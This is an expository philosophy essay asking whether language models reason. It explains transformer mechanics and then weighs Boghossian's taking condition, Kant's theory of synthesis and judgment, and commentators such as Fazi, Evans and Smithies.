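# Whether a language model that only transforms representations can count as reasoning

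## The question, and what a language model does when it answers

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. If you give it the sentences "All whales are mammals" and "All mammals have kidneys" and ask what follows about whales, it will answer that all whales have kidneys. The answer is right, and has to be if the two sentences are true. Philosophers call this kind of two-premise argument a syllogism, and they disagree about whether the model has reasoned in answering. Some hold that it cannot have, because it only turned text into lists of numbers, changed the numbers and turned the result back into text, whereas an inference is a step that a reasoner makes from premises it accepts to a conclusion it draws from them. Others hold that inference, in both people and machines, is just the right kind of computation over representations.

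Whether models reason is a separate question from how well they perform. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI "general-purpose reasoning model" solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. A philosopher who denies that models reason can accept that result, because her objection is to calling the process that produced it reasoning.

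### From the premises to the word "kidneys"

Before the network processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The cuts don't always fall where a linguist would put them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Treating each word as one token is a harmless simplification for the whale syllogism.

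The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) set during training so that tokens with similar meanings have similar vectors. It also adds information about each token's position in the sequence. Position matters to the logic because "All mammals are whales" contains the same words as the first premise but would not support the conclusion.

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. For each position *i*, an attention head computes a weight for every token up to and including the one at *i*, and outputs the weighted sum *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where each *v* is a vector computed from one token and the weights sum to one. Many heads do this in parallel, and they come to specialise during training. One may link a verb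 to its subject, and another may link a pronoun to its noun. The second part, a small network called a feedforward block, then alters each vector further. By the upper layers, the vector at "whales" can also carry information from the earlier sentence that called whales mammals.

Suppose the text so far ends "So all whales have". The model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. With three candidates and invented scores of 5 for "kidneys", 3 for "lungs" and 1 for "fins", the probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. Before applying softmax, the program can divide the scores by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to about 67, 24 and 9 percent, and at zero the program takes the top candidate. One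 run from input text to probabilities is called a forward pass.

The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the same whole network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, points out that if the program always picks the most probable token, and "sat" is the most probable after "The cat", then the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to exactly the same text. The next forward pass is also the same whether the user typed "So all whales" or the model produced it, provided the tokens are the same.

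"Transformation" here means turning one representation into another by a fixed procedure, whether or not anyone draws a conclusion. Everything a language model does between receiving the tokens and producing the final probabilities is literally transformation in this sense. Højer writes that the input is "transformed iteratively", and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write that the network "implements a complex transformation from input to output". The same weights and tokens give the same probabilities. Choosing a token is different when chance is involved, because the token is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. Engineers call almost any pattern of activity inside a network a "representation" if it correlates with something in the input, but most philosophers require more than that before they will say that a vector is about whales.

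### Where the mapping comes from

During pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The loss measures how bad each prediction was, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that token is "kidneys", a probability of 87 percent gives a loss of about 0.14, and 2 percent gives a loss of about 3.9. An algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes in a rule for syllogisms, so if the trained network has one, it is there because it helped with prediction or because later training put it there.

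That later training often uses rewards. In one common method, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further changes to the language model's weights. Developers of so-called reasoning models add a stage of reinforcement learning that favours extended working before the answer.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed, or "frozen" (Millière and Buckner 2024), while it is in use. Telling the model that whales are mammals doesn't change its weights. The premise exists only as tokens in the context and as the vectors the network computes from them. This is awkward for anyone who thinks of reasoning as a change in what the reasoner believes, because they have to explain what has changed in the model.

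A chain of thought is text that a model produces before its answer and that becomes part of its input. Asked about whales, the model might first write "Whales are mammals, so whatever all mammals have, whales have", and the forward pass that produces "kidneys" would then process that sentence too. This extends what a model can compute, because some problems with many serial steps can't be solved in a single forward pass. But the answer may not depend on the content of the written steps, and experimenters have tested whether it does.

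### Two views of one computation

On the agential view, inference requires a reasoner who draws the conclusion, so transformation alone is never enough. Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) is an influential statement of this view. He argues that reasoning is something we do to find out what our other beliefs support, rather than something that happens to us or that parts of us do for us. His "taking condition" says that the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it because of that. It is not enough for beliefs about whales and mammals to cause a belief about kidneys. This challenge is hard to dismiss in the model's case. The account of weights, vectors and scores above seems complete, yet it includes no step where anything accepts that whales are mammals or appreciates that this and the second premise together establish the conclusion. Extra layers would only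 add more steps of the same kind.

On the computational view, nothing is missing. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat unconscious inferences as no less central than conscious ones. They locate inference in "bare inferential transitions", which are changes from one thought to another that follow a logical rule built into the mind. Such a rule depends on how thoughts are structured, not on what they are about. A rule that leads from "All A are B" and "All B have C" to "All A have C" works whether A stands for whales or violins. If a mind contains that rule and moves from the premises to the conclusion because of it, a further act of drawing the conclusion seems unnecessary. A complete lower-level account of what a language model does also proves little about whether it reasons, because brain activity has such an account too. Millière and Buckner observe that being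 describable as neurons firing is a poor reason to conclude that a brain cannot implement cognition.

Both sides can accept the same engineering facts about the tokens, the attention weights, the softmax and the loop. They disagree about what has to be true of a process for it to be an inference, so the agential theorist's case does not depend on an undiscovered gap in the mechanism.

So neither view by itself settles whether language models reason. A machine can fail the computational standard. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves exclude association, in which one mental state calls up another without any rule or reason connecting them. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. The agential standard does not mention brains, and a machine would meet it if it could take premises to support a conclusion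 and draw the conclusion for that reason.

### Entailment, inference and basing

Entailment is a relation between propositions in which, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. That whales have kidneys follows from the two premises whether or not anyone puts them together. Inference is the mental process of reaching a conclusion from premises, and Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argued that no rule of logic is a rule for conducting inference. Suppose a biologist believes both premises, then dissects a healthy whale and finds no kidneys. Her premises still entail that the kidneys are there, but it may be sensible for her to stop believing that all mammals have them. The premises also entail that all whales either have kidneys or play the violin, but storing that would waste her limited memory. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent,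 should be only 81 percent sure that both are true, even though together they entail their conjunction. So when a model's output respects an entailment, that is a fact about how the output sentence relates to the premises, and it would be equally true of a syllogism printed on a card.

Engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model, as opposed to training it. In this sense, a server performs inference even if it completes "So all whales have" with "bananas". Gottlieb and colleagues note that whether this is also inference in the philosophers' sense is part of the question. Statisticians use the word in a third sense, to mean generalising from a sample. Højer relies on that sense when he proposes that researchers say "inference" instead of "reasoning" when they describe language models. Many philosophers treat the two words as synonyms, so they could easily think he is conceding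 what he means to deny. This report uses both words for the mental process.

It also matters who or what does the inferring. Drayson, in *Psychology, personal and subpersonal*, defines an explanation as personal when it attributes psychological phenomena to the person, and subpersonal when it attributes them to something below that level, such as a part of the brain. Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in 1969, as Drayson recounts in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*. A woman who reads the two premises and concludes that whales have kidneys has made an inference. Her early visual system solved a problem when it worked out the shapes of the letters, but she did not infer the letters. Gottlieb and colleagues apply this point to machines, arguing that a capacity can involve inference without its owner making any. An inference-like procedure in some middle layer would therefore leave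 open whether *the model* concluded anything.

A critic of machine reasoning can hold that reasoning requires a whole thinker without accepting Boghossian's further condition that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reject his condition but still treat inference as a personal-level phenomenon, in contrast to subpersonal information-processing. On the account in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, inference requires only the right kind of causal dependence between a person's representations of premises and conclusion, and it may be unconscious.

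Having a reason for a belief is different from believing something for that reason. A sailor might know both premises and yet believe that whales have kidneys only because his grandmother told him so. He has a good argument, but his belief isn't based on it. Philosophers call this relation between a belief and the reason for which it is held "basing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most of them analyse it in terms of the reason causing the belief. But the reason has to cause the belief in the right way. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence for it.

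Language models raise both worries. The premises are in the prompt, but the model may give "kidneys" a high probability because of passages about whales in its training text. Or the word "mammals" in the prompt may raise the probability of "kidneys" merely because the two words often appear together in anatomy books. A premise would then have caused the conclusion without being its basis.

Kevin McCain and Ru Ye try to repair the causal account in different ways. McCain requires that the reason directly cause the belief, which means roughly that intervening on the reason, with the other causes set aside, would change the belief. Ye requires that the reason cause the belief *because* the believer thinks it supports the belief. One could hope to test a machine for McCain's condition, but Ye's brings back something very like the requirement that a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion.

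Writers on all sides often use "transition" to mean any change from one mental state to another. Gottlieb and colleagues count the jump from PARIS to FRANCE by association as a mental transition, and even Boghossian writes of transitions that could not be inferences. From here on, "transition" means a step that a reasoner makes from premises it accepts to a conclusion, because of those premises. Looser uses are flagged. This definition does not settle the question in favor of the agential view, because the dispute is about what it takes to be a reasoner, to accept a premise, and to draw a conclusion because of it.

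### What the evidence could settle

We can determine from Kant's texts what he meant by judging and inferring, and so whether people who invoke him against machine reasoning interpret him correctly. These texts are not evidence about what happens in a transformer. We need arguments about the nature of inference to establish what would count as an inference, and experimental results cannot answer the main question until we have at least partly established that.

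Arguments from how models are built and trained are most useful for setting limits. Mathematicians can prove that a given kind of transformer cannot solve certain problems, however it is trained. To find out what training has produced within those limits, one has to examine the trained model. Behavioural tests are the obvious place to start. The running example is a bad test because a model could simply recall that whales have kidneys. An experimenter would do better to use invented animals, or premises that lead validly to an absurd conclusion. Consistent success would be evidence against mere recall, but it would not identify the process that produced the answers.

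Interventions test that process more directly. If researchers can find the internal state that encodes "whales are mammals", they can alter it and see whether "kidneys" becomes less probable. The result would be direct evidence about whether the answer is based on that premise, as causal theorists understand basing. Researchers can also check whether the same mechanism operates when the premises are about violins, as a logical rule would require. Intervening on a chain of thought is simpler because the steps are written out. Researchers can delete "whales are mammals" or replace it with something false, and see whether the model still arrives at "kidneys".

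## What Kant says about taking in, judging and inferring

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that a thought has to belong to someone and that judging is more than associating. Both ideas underlie the agential view, and both appear in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). Scholars cite the two editions as A and B, so "B131" is page 131 of the 1787 edition. Kant wanted to know what must be true for a mind to know any object at all, so his account starts well before inference, with how a mind takes things in.

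### Running through and holding together

Kant argues at A99 that a mind has only one undivided representation at any single instant. Suppose you watch a whale's head, flank and tail pass by. To see them as several things, and also as parts of one view, you have to run through them and hold them together. Kant calls this act the synthesis of apprehension. He uses "synthesis" generally for putting different representations together and grasping them in one cognition, and "manifold" for the variety that is put together.

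Apprehension, which Kant discusses at A98–100, can't work alone. The mind must also bring back what has just passed, which Kant calls reproduction in imagination (A100–102). His example is drawing a line in thought. Someone who kept forgetting the earlier parts would never have the whole line. A thinker must also recognise that what she thinks now is the same as what she thought a moment ago, which requires a concept. Kant calls this recognition and illustrates it with counting (from A103). Someone who forgets that she has been adding units one by one will not know that she has reached a number.

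Reproduction is the part of Kant's account closest to what a language model learns. Representations that have often followed one another become linked, he says, so that one calls up the other. If cinnabar, a red mineral, were sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes light and sometimes heavy, seeing its colour would not lead anyone to think of its weight. Pretraining depends on regularities in much the same way. But Kant uses the example to argue that such habits presuppose a deeper unity among our representations, so he would not have accepted that habit fully explains even seeing the whale.

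Kant uses "apprehension" to mean an act, not passive reception. The senses supply a manifold, but he writes at the start of §15 that its combination "can never come to us through the senses". This is a problem for the obvious Kantian argument against machines, that a language model takes things in but doesn't infer anything from them. On Kant's account, taking something in already requires an act of combination, so a program doesn't apprehend anything merely by receiving the word "whale". Whether a machine performs such acts is part of the dispute.

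It is less clear what mental capacities apprehension requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment*, some scholars hold that all synthesis is conceptual, while others find in Kant a sensible kind that people share with animals that lack reason. If such animals do share it, apprehension doesn't need a subject that judges.

### What we know immediately and what we infer

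Much later in the *Critique*, at A303/B359, Kant uses a triangle to distinguish immediate knowledge from inference. We know immediately that a figure with three straight sides has three angles, but we only infer that those angles add up to two right angles, or 180 degrees. A geometer might infer this by drawing a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side, then showing that the three angles along that line match the triangle's own.

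Kant adds that we infer so constantly that we stop noticing it, and then think we have perceived what we have only inferred. So he did not think an inference had to feel like one, which makes it harder to cite him against unconscious inference.

Kant then lists, at B360, what every inference contains. *Peculiarities of Kant's Interpretation of the Term 'Consequence'* (Petrovskaya, 2024) translates the list as a proposition that serves as the ground, a conclusion that flows from it, and a "consequence" that ties the truth of the conclusion inevitably to the truth of the ground. This "consequence" is close to what logicians now call entailment, so Kant treats entailment as only one part of an inference.

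There is more detail in Kant's *Logic*, a lecture manual that his follower Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled and published in 1800. Because Jäsche put it together, it has less authority than the *Critique*. Still, Kant never published a self-contained presentation of formal logic himself, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* points out, so readers have to make do with it. In §41 he defines inferring as the function of thinking by which we derive one judgment from another. (The English translation of 1819 has "syllogising" here, and calls every inference a syllogism, which hides the distinction Kant draws next.)

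An immediate inference goes from one judgment to another without any judgment in between. This is a different sense of "immediate" from the one in the triangle example, where what we know immediately is not inferred at all. An immediate inference changes only the form of a judgment and keeps its concepts the same. From "All whales are mammals" you can derive "Nothing that is not a mammal is a whale" and "Some mammals are whales", though most logicians today would add that the second follows only if there are whales. You can't derive "All mammals are whales", because "mammal" covers more than "whale" does. Universal negatives can be reversed directly, so "No whale is a fish" gives you "No fish is a whale". Inferences like these are convenient for testing language models because they need so little material.

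Kant classes "All men are mortal; therefore Caius is mortal" as mediate, although it looks just as short, because it needs another judgment, that Caius is a man, which brings in a new concept. Written out in full, it is an ordinary syllogism, which Kant calls an inference of reason. He analyses a syllogism as the application of a rule. In the whale example, "All mammals have kidneys" is the rule, and being a mammal is its condition. "All whales are mammals" places whales under that condition, and the conclusion applies the rule to them. In §57 Kant states the principle behind every such inference, that whatever falls under the condition of a rule falls under the rule itself.

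In §56, Kant defines an inference of reason as "the knowledge of the necessity of a proposition", which the reasoner gains by bringing something under a universal rule. This is more demanding than his definition of inference in general. To infer in this sense that whales have kidneys, the reasoner has to know that it must be so, given the rule, and not just come to believe it.

Kant's classification only partly fits the present debate. Philosophers now often illustrate inference with *modus ponens*, the step from "If it is raining, the streets are wet" and "It is raining" to "The streets are wet". Kant says in a note to §75 that this is not strictly an inference of reason, because it has no middle term like "mammal" in the syllogism. He considers it closer to an immediate consequence.

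A short program could carry out most of these derivations by rearranging words. Kant would not have to call that inferring, because he defines inference as deriving one judgment from another. So whether a machine infers, in his sense, depends on whether it judges.

### Where "apprehension" and "transition" come from

The contrast between *apprehension*, which takes things in, and *transition*, which moves from premises to a conclusion, is a later construction from A98–100 and A303/B359. Kant doesn't discuss inference in his account of apprehension, and in the triangle passage he contrasts inference with immediate knowledge. Immediate knowledge differs from apprehension because someone who knows that a triangle has three angles has already made a judgment.

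Two commentators use "transition", but neither pairs it with apprehension, and they use it in nearly opposite ways. Petrovskaya uses it to explain Kant's term *Folgerung*, which she takes to cover both the resulting proposition and the impulse that carries a thinker from premises to conclusion. The phrase "transition from premises to the conclusion" is hers, not Kant's. Tegtmeyer (2022), in *Knowledge, Objectivity, and Self-Consciousness*, uses "transition" for a move between formulas in a formal system, which someone can make without giving the formulas any meaning. He mentions such moves only to distinguish them from what he means by inference.

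Petrovskaya also reports an 1898 complaint by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce that Kant never asked what immediate inferences are. Peirce said Kant hid the question from himself by calling them *Folgerungen* instead of *Schlüsse*, the usual German word for inferences. Petrovskaya replies that Kant's *Logic* does call them *Schlüsse*. She seems right about the vocabulary, but Peirce's main complaint still holds, because Kant gives rules for when one judgment follows from another and says very little about what a thinker does to get from one to the other.

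### The "I think"

The passage that matters most to the agential view is B131–132, where Kant writes that the "I think" must be *able* to accompany all my representations, since a representation that I could never think would be nothing to me. He adds that this condition applies to my representations "even if I am not conscious of them as such", so I need not keep telling myself that I am thinking. But each of my representations must be able to join the others in one self-consciousness. Without that unity, he says at B134, I would have as many-coloured and diverse a self as I have representations.

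The point also applies fairly directly to inference. Suppose Anna believes that all whales are mammals, and Ben, who has never met her, believes that all mammals have kidneys. Neither can infer that whales have kidneys, because that requires one person to hold both premises together. An agential theorist can say that the same is true inside a machine, and that two vectors encoding the premises are not enough for an inference unless something holds both premises as its own.

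Kant also contrasts associating with judging (B141–142). He defines a judgment as the way to bring given cognitions "to the objective unity of apperception" (his word for self-consciousness), in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The word "is" marks this unity. Association only lets me say that when I carry a body I feel its weight. When I judge that the body *is* heavy, I claim that body and weight belong together in the object, whatever I happen to feel. That claim can still be contingent or false.

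"Mammal" brings "kidney" to mind for someone who only associates, whereas someone who judges that mammals have kidneys makes a claim about mammals that could be wrong. Gottlieb and colleagues raise a worry Kant would have recognised when they suggest that language models may only associate.

Kant was not always so strict about the word "judgment". In §40 of the *Logic*, he counts "In touching a stone we feel warmth" as a judgment of perception, even though it concerns only the person touching the stone, and "The stone is warm" as a judgment of experience. A critic who quotes B141 against machines is relying on the stricter definition, by which every judgment has objective unity.

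At B131–142, Kant discusses having representations and making judgments, but not inference. Nor does he say that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion, which is Boghossian's much later requirement. Kant comes closest to it in the *Logic*, where he writes of "knowledge of the necessity" (§56) and remarks that consciousness of necessity always accompanies the conclusion (§60).

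### Inference as a kind of synthesis

In his dissertation, Tegtmeyer starts from those remarks about necessity and argues that inferring is a kind of synthesis, like forming concepts and making judgments. All three combine representations, but the thinker regards a concept as something one *could* judge, a judgment as something one *does* judge, and a conclusion as something one *must* judge.

According to Tegtmeyer, a grasp of the whole has to guide synthesis. He contrasts a heap of stones left by a rockfall with a wall. No stone in the heap is where it is for the sake of the heap, but a mason has the idea of the wall from the start and places each stone accordingly. Synthesis is more like the wall, except that the thinker's awareness of the unity is part of the unity itself, whereas the wall exists whether or not anyone is thinking about it.

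He applies this to "All humans are mortal; Socrates is human; so Socrates is mortal". Suppose I think of Socrates as human and, in the same consciousness, think of being human as enough for being mortal. Then I am already thinking of Socrates as mortal, and there is no gap left for a further act to cross. *Modus ponens* takes a little more work:

- I judge "if p, then q" and "p" in one consciousness.
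- I can't add "not-q" to that consciousness without contradicting myself.
- To be aware that "not-q" is impossible is to be aware that I must judge "q".
- So in holding the premises together I judge "q".

Tegtmeyer makes the awareness that a conclusion follows part of the act of combining the premises. This is meant to avoid two problems. If my premises merely cause my conclusion, I may be unable to say why I hold it. But if I also need a separate thought that the conclusion follows, I seem to need yet another thought to connect that one to the rest.

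The last step of the *modus ponens* argument is doubtful. People who see that their premises lead to "q" sometimes give up a premise, like the biologist who found a healthy whale without kidneys. Tegtmeyer could reply that the biologist is no counterexample because she no longer holds the premises together. But then "holding together" means almost the same as "drawing the conclusion", and we learn less about inference from the argument than it first seemed. The proposal also goes beyond Kant's text. Kant says at A307/B364 that we judge the conclusion "by means of" bringing something under a rule, and Tegtmeyer concedes in a footnote that this wording is compatible with drawing the conclusion as an extra step.

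If Tegtmeyer is right, taking in and inferring are less distinct than they seem, because apprehending a whale and concluding that it has kidneys are both acts of synthesis. But this doesn't bring machines any closer to inferring. Tegtmeyer doesn't count moves in uninterpreted formal systems as inference, or computational processes such as the one by which the visual system finds the edges of objects. His definition also requires the reasoner to be conscious that the conclusion follows.

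### Synthesis without a self

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Fazi argues that a language model already performs synthesis, because it produces language by bringing many internal representations into a unified whole. She argues that this unity is that of a structure and not of a self. The result, in her account, is a "world within" that is coherent without referring to ours. Her original 2024 article gives the example of a model that connects the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", though it has no childhood memories of summers by the Mediterranean.

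Kant gives Fazi some support, because the subject of thought in the *Critique* isn't a particular person with a biography. She quotes his description of it as "wholly empty of content" and takes it to be a formal condition that need not be human. If she is right, a theory can omit personality and feelings without omitting anything Kant's account needs.

Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, agrees with Fazi that models produce real language and do so by synthesis, but he does not believe in the separate world she describes. He relies on Donald Davidson, who argued in 1974 that we can't make sense of a language entirely closed to translation into ours, because we would have no reason to call it a language. Denson says we can identify a chatbot's hallucinations, such as an invented book, only because we assume that most of what the model produces concerns the same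 things we talk about. He also thinks that Fazi's search for a machine counterpart to Kant's self-consciousness retains a human-centred picture of representation. He would prefer to start from Edmund Husserl and the early Jean-Paul Sartre, for whom experience can be unified before any "I" reflects on it.

Fazi replies that a hallucination is an error for the human reader, but for the model it is the ordinary product of predicting probable text. She adds that people and machines exchange tokens without necessarily exchanging meanings. She calls the model's unity "self-reflexive rather than self-reflective", meaning that the structure refers to itself but doesn't contemplate itself. She says she is not attributing self-awareness to it, and she reserves judgment on whether it understands anything. She also doesn't hold "computational Kantianism", the view that Kant's categories are computational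 operations.

Denson seems right that readers have to assume "All whales have kidneys" is about whales, since otherwise nobody could call it correct. But this is a point about interpreting the output, and it leaves open what happened in the model. Fazi is right that Kant's "I" is formal, but she gives up the awareness of synthesis along with the psychology. Kant writes that the identity of self-consciousness "is possible only through the consciousness of this synthesis" (B133). A structure that is not aware of its own combining may do something that resembles synthesis, but it lacks the feature an agential theorist wants from Kant.

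An attention head's weighted sum of information from "whales" and "mammals" resembles what Kant describes as running through a manifold and holding it together. But a sum can combine several items without anything representing them *as* several, which is what Kant wanted apprehension to explain. Researchers can investigate whether the items are still distinguishable in later layers, but whether that would amount to representing them as several is a philosophical question that Fazi's account doesn't settle.

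### Kant's theory as a computer program

In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) wrote a program to Kant's specification. He reads the first half of the *Critique* as a description of what any physical system would have to do to have experience. To make sense of a stream of sensor readings, such a system must reinterpret the readings as representing an external world of objects that persist over time and change according to general laws.

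The Apperception Engine searches for an explicit theory, written in symbols, that explains the readings and satisfies a set of unity conditions that Evans takes from Kant. Intuitions, which are representations of particular things, must be connected by relations between pairs of them. Evans derives Kant's categories from those relations, as predicates. He reports that the program can produce human-readable theories from very little data because the unity conditions narrow the search so much.

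The engine isn't a language model. Evans thinks that predicting the next item in a sequence may be part of making sense of it but isn't enough, which is a reason to think a language model would fall short of his standard. He sees neural networks as continuing the empiricist tradition and logic-based learning as continuing the rationalist one. Kant tried to unite those two schools, so Evans looks to him for a way to combine the two kinds of machine.

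Evans has shown that one interpretation of Kant is precise enough to run on a computer. That is an achievement, but it isn't strong evidence that the interpretation is correct. Evans himself warns that forcing Kant into a program may distort him beyond recognition. He also has to choose between rival accounts of intuition. Some scholars think an intuition is a relation between a mind and an actual object, while others, including Evans, think it is a mental representation that may not correspond to any actual object. He defends his choice partly on the grounds that it can be programmed, whereas he can't see how to begin programming the alternative. Scholars on the other side could fairly say that the program leaves out contact with objects, which they consider the defining feature of intuition.

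### How far Kant's texts reach

Kant's theory does not limit reasoning to our species. Evans notes that Kant applies the word "human" to any agent that perceives things in space and time and has separate faculties of sensibility and understanding. A robot might qualify, but a model that receives only text is a harder case because it is unclear what would count as its sensibility.

Both sides can draw on Kant's *Logic*. Kant begins by saying that everything in nature happens according to rules, including the fall of water and the walking of animals. If water conforms to rules without reasoning, then a model doesn't show that it reasons just by giving answers that conform to the rules of the syllogism. But Kant also says that people speak grammatically without knowing any grammar, so a reasoner doesn't have to be able to state the rules she follows. Someone who holds the computational view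 can accept both remarks and say that reasoners differ from water because their rules operate on representations.

It is also doubtful that Kant was describing a mechanism. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he borrows the legal distinction between questions of fact and questions of right. How we acquired a concept such as *cause* is a question of fact, but Kant asks the question of right, which is what entitles us to apply the concept to objects. He likewise treats logic as the study of how we ought to think, not of how we do. Evans reads the *Critique* as a kind of psychology, though not an empirical one, while Fazi insists that it isn't psychology of any kind. If Fazi is right, nobody could confirm or refute Kant's account of synthesis by examining a network's weights, although one could still ask whether a network meets the conditions Kant lays down.

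A critic of machine reasoning can therefore cite Kant for the claims that associating is not judging and that a conclusion needs one thinker who has all the premises. Whether language models only associate is a question of fact about trained networks, which she can't settle by citing Kant. Before she can say that the "I think" could not accompany a model's representations, she also has to decide whether the "I" would be the network with its fixed weights, a single run of it, or whatever persists through one conversation.

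## The argument that inference needs a reasoner

Kant's "I think" requires one thinker who has all the premises, but it does not explain how she gets from them to the conclusion. The German logician Gottlob Frege answered in a posthumously published piece on logic that to infer is to judge something because we are "cognisant of other truths" that justify it. Boghossian built the leading modern case for the agential view on that definition.

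### Causing a belief without being a reason for it

*Inference Without the Taking Condition*, by Declan Smithies, uses an example from John Turri. Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted, and a random malfunction in his brain causes this belief to make him believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. Nobody would say that Wilt inferred the second belief from the first. In the case of the spilled tea, one could object that the first belief causes the second too indirectly. Wilt's first belief causes his second directly, but it still isn't his reason for holding it.

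Boghossian's own example is a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having so much fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. Unlike Wilt's thoughts, these two have related contents. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith holds that when representations interact on the basis of their content, that is already reasoning. Boghossian (2019) replies in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* that the depressive's thoughts also interact in this way, but he is not inferring one from the other.

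Requiring that the premise really support the conclusion would exclude the depressive, but it would also exclude everyone who reasons badly, such as a gambler who infers from five reds in a row that black is due. Boghossian concludes that the depressive fails to infer because he doesn't *take* the fact that he is having fun to support his thought about suffering.

On Boghossian's definition, a thinker infers q from p when she judges q because she takes the presumed truth of p to support q. The taking condition requires this of every inference. Unlike Frege, Boghossian allows people to infer from falsehoods they believe. He also drops Frege's word "cognisant", because people can only be cognisant of what is true, so keeping the word would rule out bad reasoning. Gottlieb and colleagues, who discuss the condition in connection with language models, ask whether a thinker still meets it when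 she is wrong that p supports q. For Boghossian she must, so a model's logical mistakes would not by themselves show that it doesn't infer.

The condition separates inference from accident less well than it first seems to. Smithies imagines that the depressive does treat his own enjoyment as evidence of widespread suffering, but that this triggers an association ending in the belief that he is the King of Spain. This is not an inference, and it still would not be one if the same kind of association happened to end in the belief about suffering. Boghossian admits in a footnote that the taking must cause the conclusion "in the right way", so he relies on an unexplained notion of drawing a conclusion. Smithies points out that Boghossian's opponents can rely on it too.

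### Responsibility for reasoning badly

The main reason for requiring a reasoner is that we criticise people for how they reason. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, lists three features of the kind of inference that matters to the theory of knowledge. The thinker makes the premises her reason for the conclusion, we can assess that reason as good or bad, and we can hold her responsible for reasoning well or badly. Responsibility requires more than being open to assessment. For example, your digestion can be good or bad, but you are at most indirectly responsible for it because you don't control it. So inferring has to be something you do and could have done differently. Boghossian thinks it is, because you are trying to find out what you have reason to believe, and you act on your view of what supports what.

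He dismisses machines in one sentence, writing that we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, but at best hold their designers, builders or users responsible. In the 2019 chapter he adds that any step could be hard-wired. A creature could be wired to go straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove. It would reach a true conclusion, but not because it approved of the step, so it would not have inferred the theorem. A critic of machine reasoning can say the same of a network whose weights take it from premises to conclusion.

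Boghossian accepts that others may call built-in steps "inferences", as long as they keep the difference in responsibility in mind. He also allows that "content-sensitive" transitions, meaning changes between mental states that depend on what the states represent, may well account for what we call inference in animals and machines. A defender of the computational view could therefore agree with him about everything that happens inside the machine.

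Mark Richard doubts that responsibility requires this much agency. Suppose the light won't go on, and you find yourself believing that you probably pulled out a wire when you changed the bulb. A process you know nothing about produced the belief, but you are responsible for it because you can check it and then keep or drop it. In much the same way, a vice-president for quality control is responsible for what other people assemble. Boghossian answers that this makes you responsible for the belief but not for the reasoning behind it. If a man doesn't know he is colour-blind, we can find his colour judgments faulty without thinking him irrational.

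That is a fair answer to Richard, but Smithies has a better objection. We also blame people who refuse for no good reason to believe what they plainly see, and Boghossian agrees that believing what you see involves no taking. If responsibility for what you base a belief on always required taking, perceptual beliefs would require it too.

### From deliberate reasoning to the child

If taking had to be a conscious thought, people would infer much less often than we suppose. Boghossian grades the cases in his 2018 paper, with numbers that echo the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of thinking into a fast System 1 and a slow System 2:

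- **2.0.** A thinker considers something she believes, asks herself what follows, sees that a certain conclusion does, and accepts it for that reason. She also knows the principle that makes the step a good one.
- **1.75.** She does the same but doesn't know the principle.
- **1.5.** You wake up, recall that it rained in the night and conclude that the streets are wet. You ask yourself no question and have no thought about support.
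- **1.25.** Jack is playing hide and seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. If she were hiding behind that tree, he reasons, she wouldn't have left her bicycle there, so she must be behind another one. Jack may not even be able to think that one thing supports another.

Boghossian counts all four as inference and excludes animals, the visual system and computers.

Boghossian concedes that the rain inference doesn't seem to involve any taking, but he argues that the taking is tacit. Someone with a new phone follows the instructions for unlocking it step by step. Later she unlocks it while thinking about other things, but she tries to recall the rule when something goes wrong, and Boghossian thinks it was guiding her all along. He also denies that introspection could settle the matter, because taking might not feel like anything in particular. You accept a great many things as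 you look round a room without any distinctive feeling of accepting them.

This defence works less well for Jack because he may never have had a thought about support, whereas the phone user once had the rule explicitly in mind. Boghossian guesses that children acquire a rough notion of "following from" at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, but he is reluctant to rely much on the mental lives of creatures we don't understand very well.

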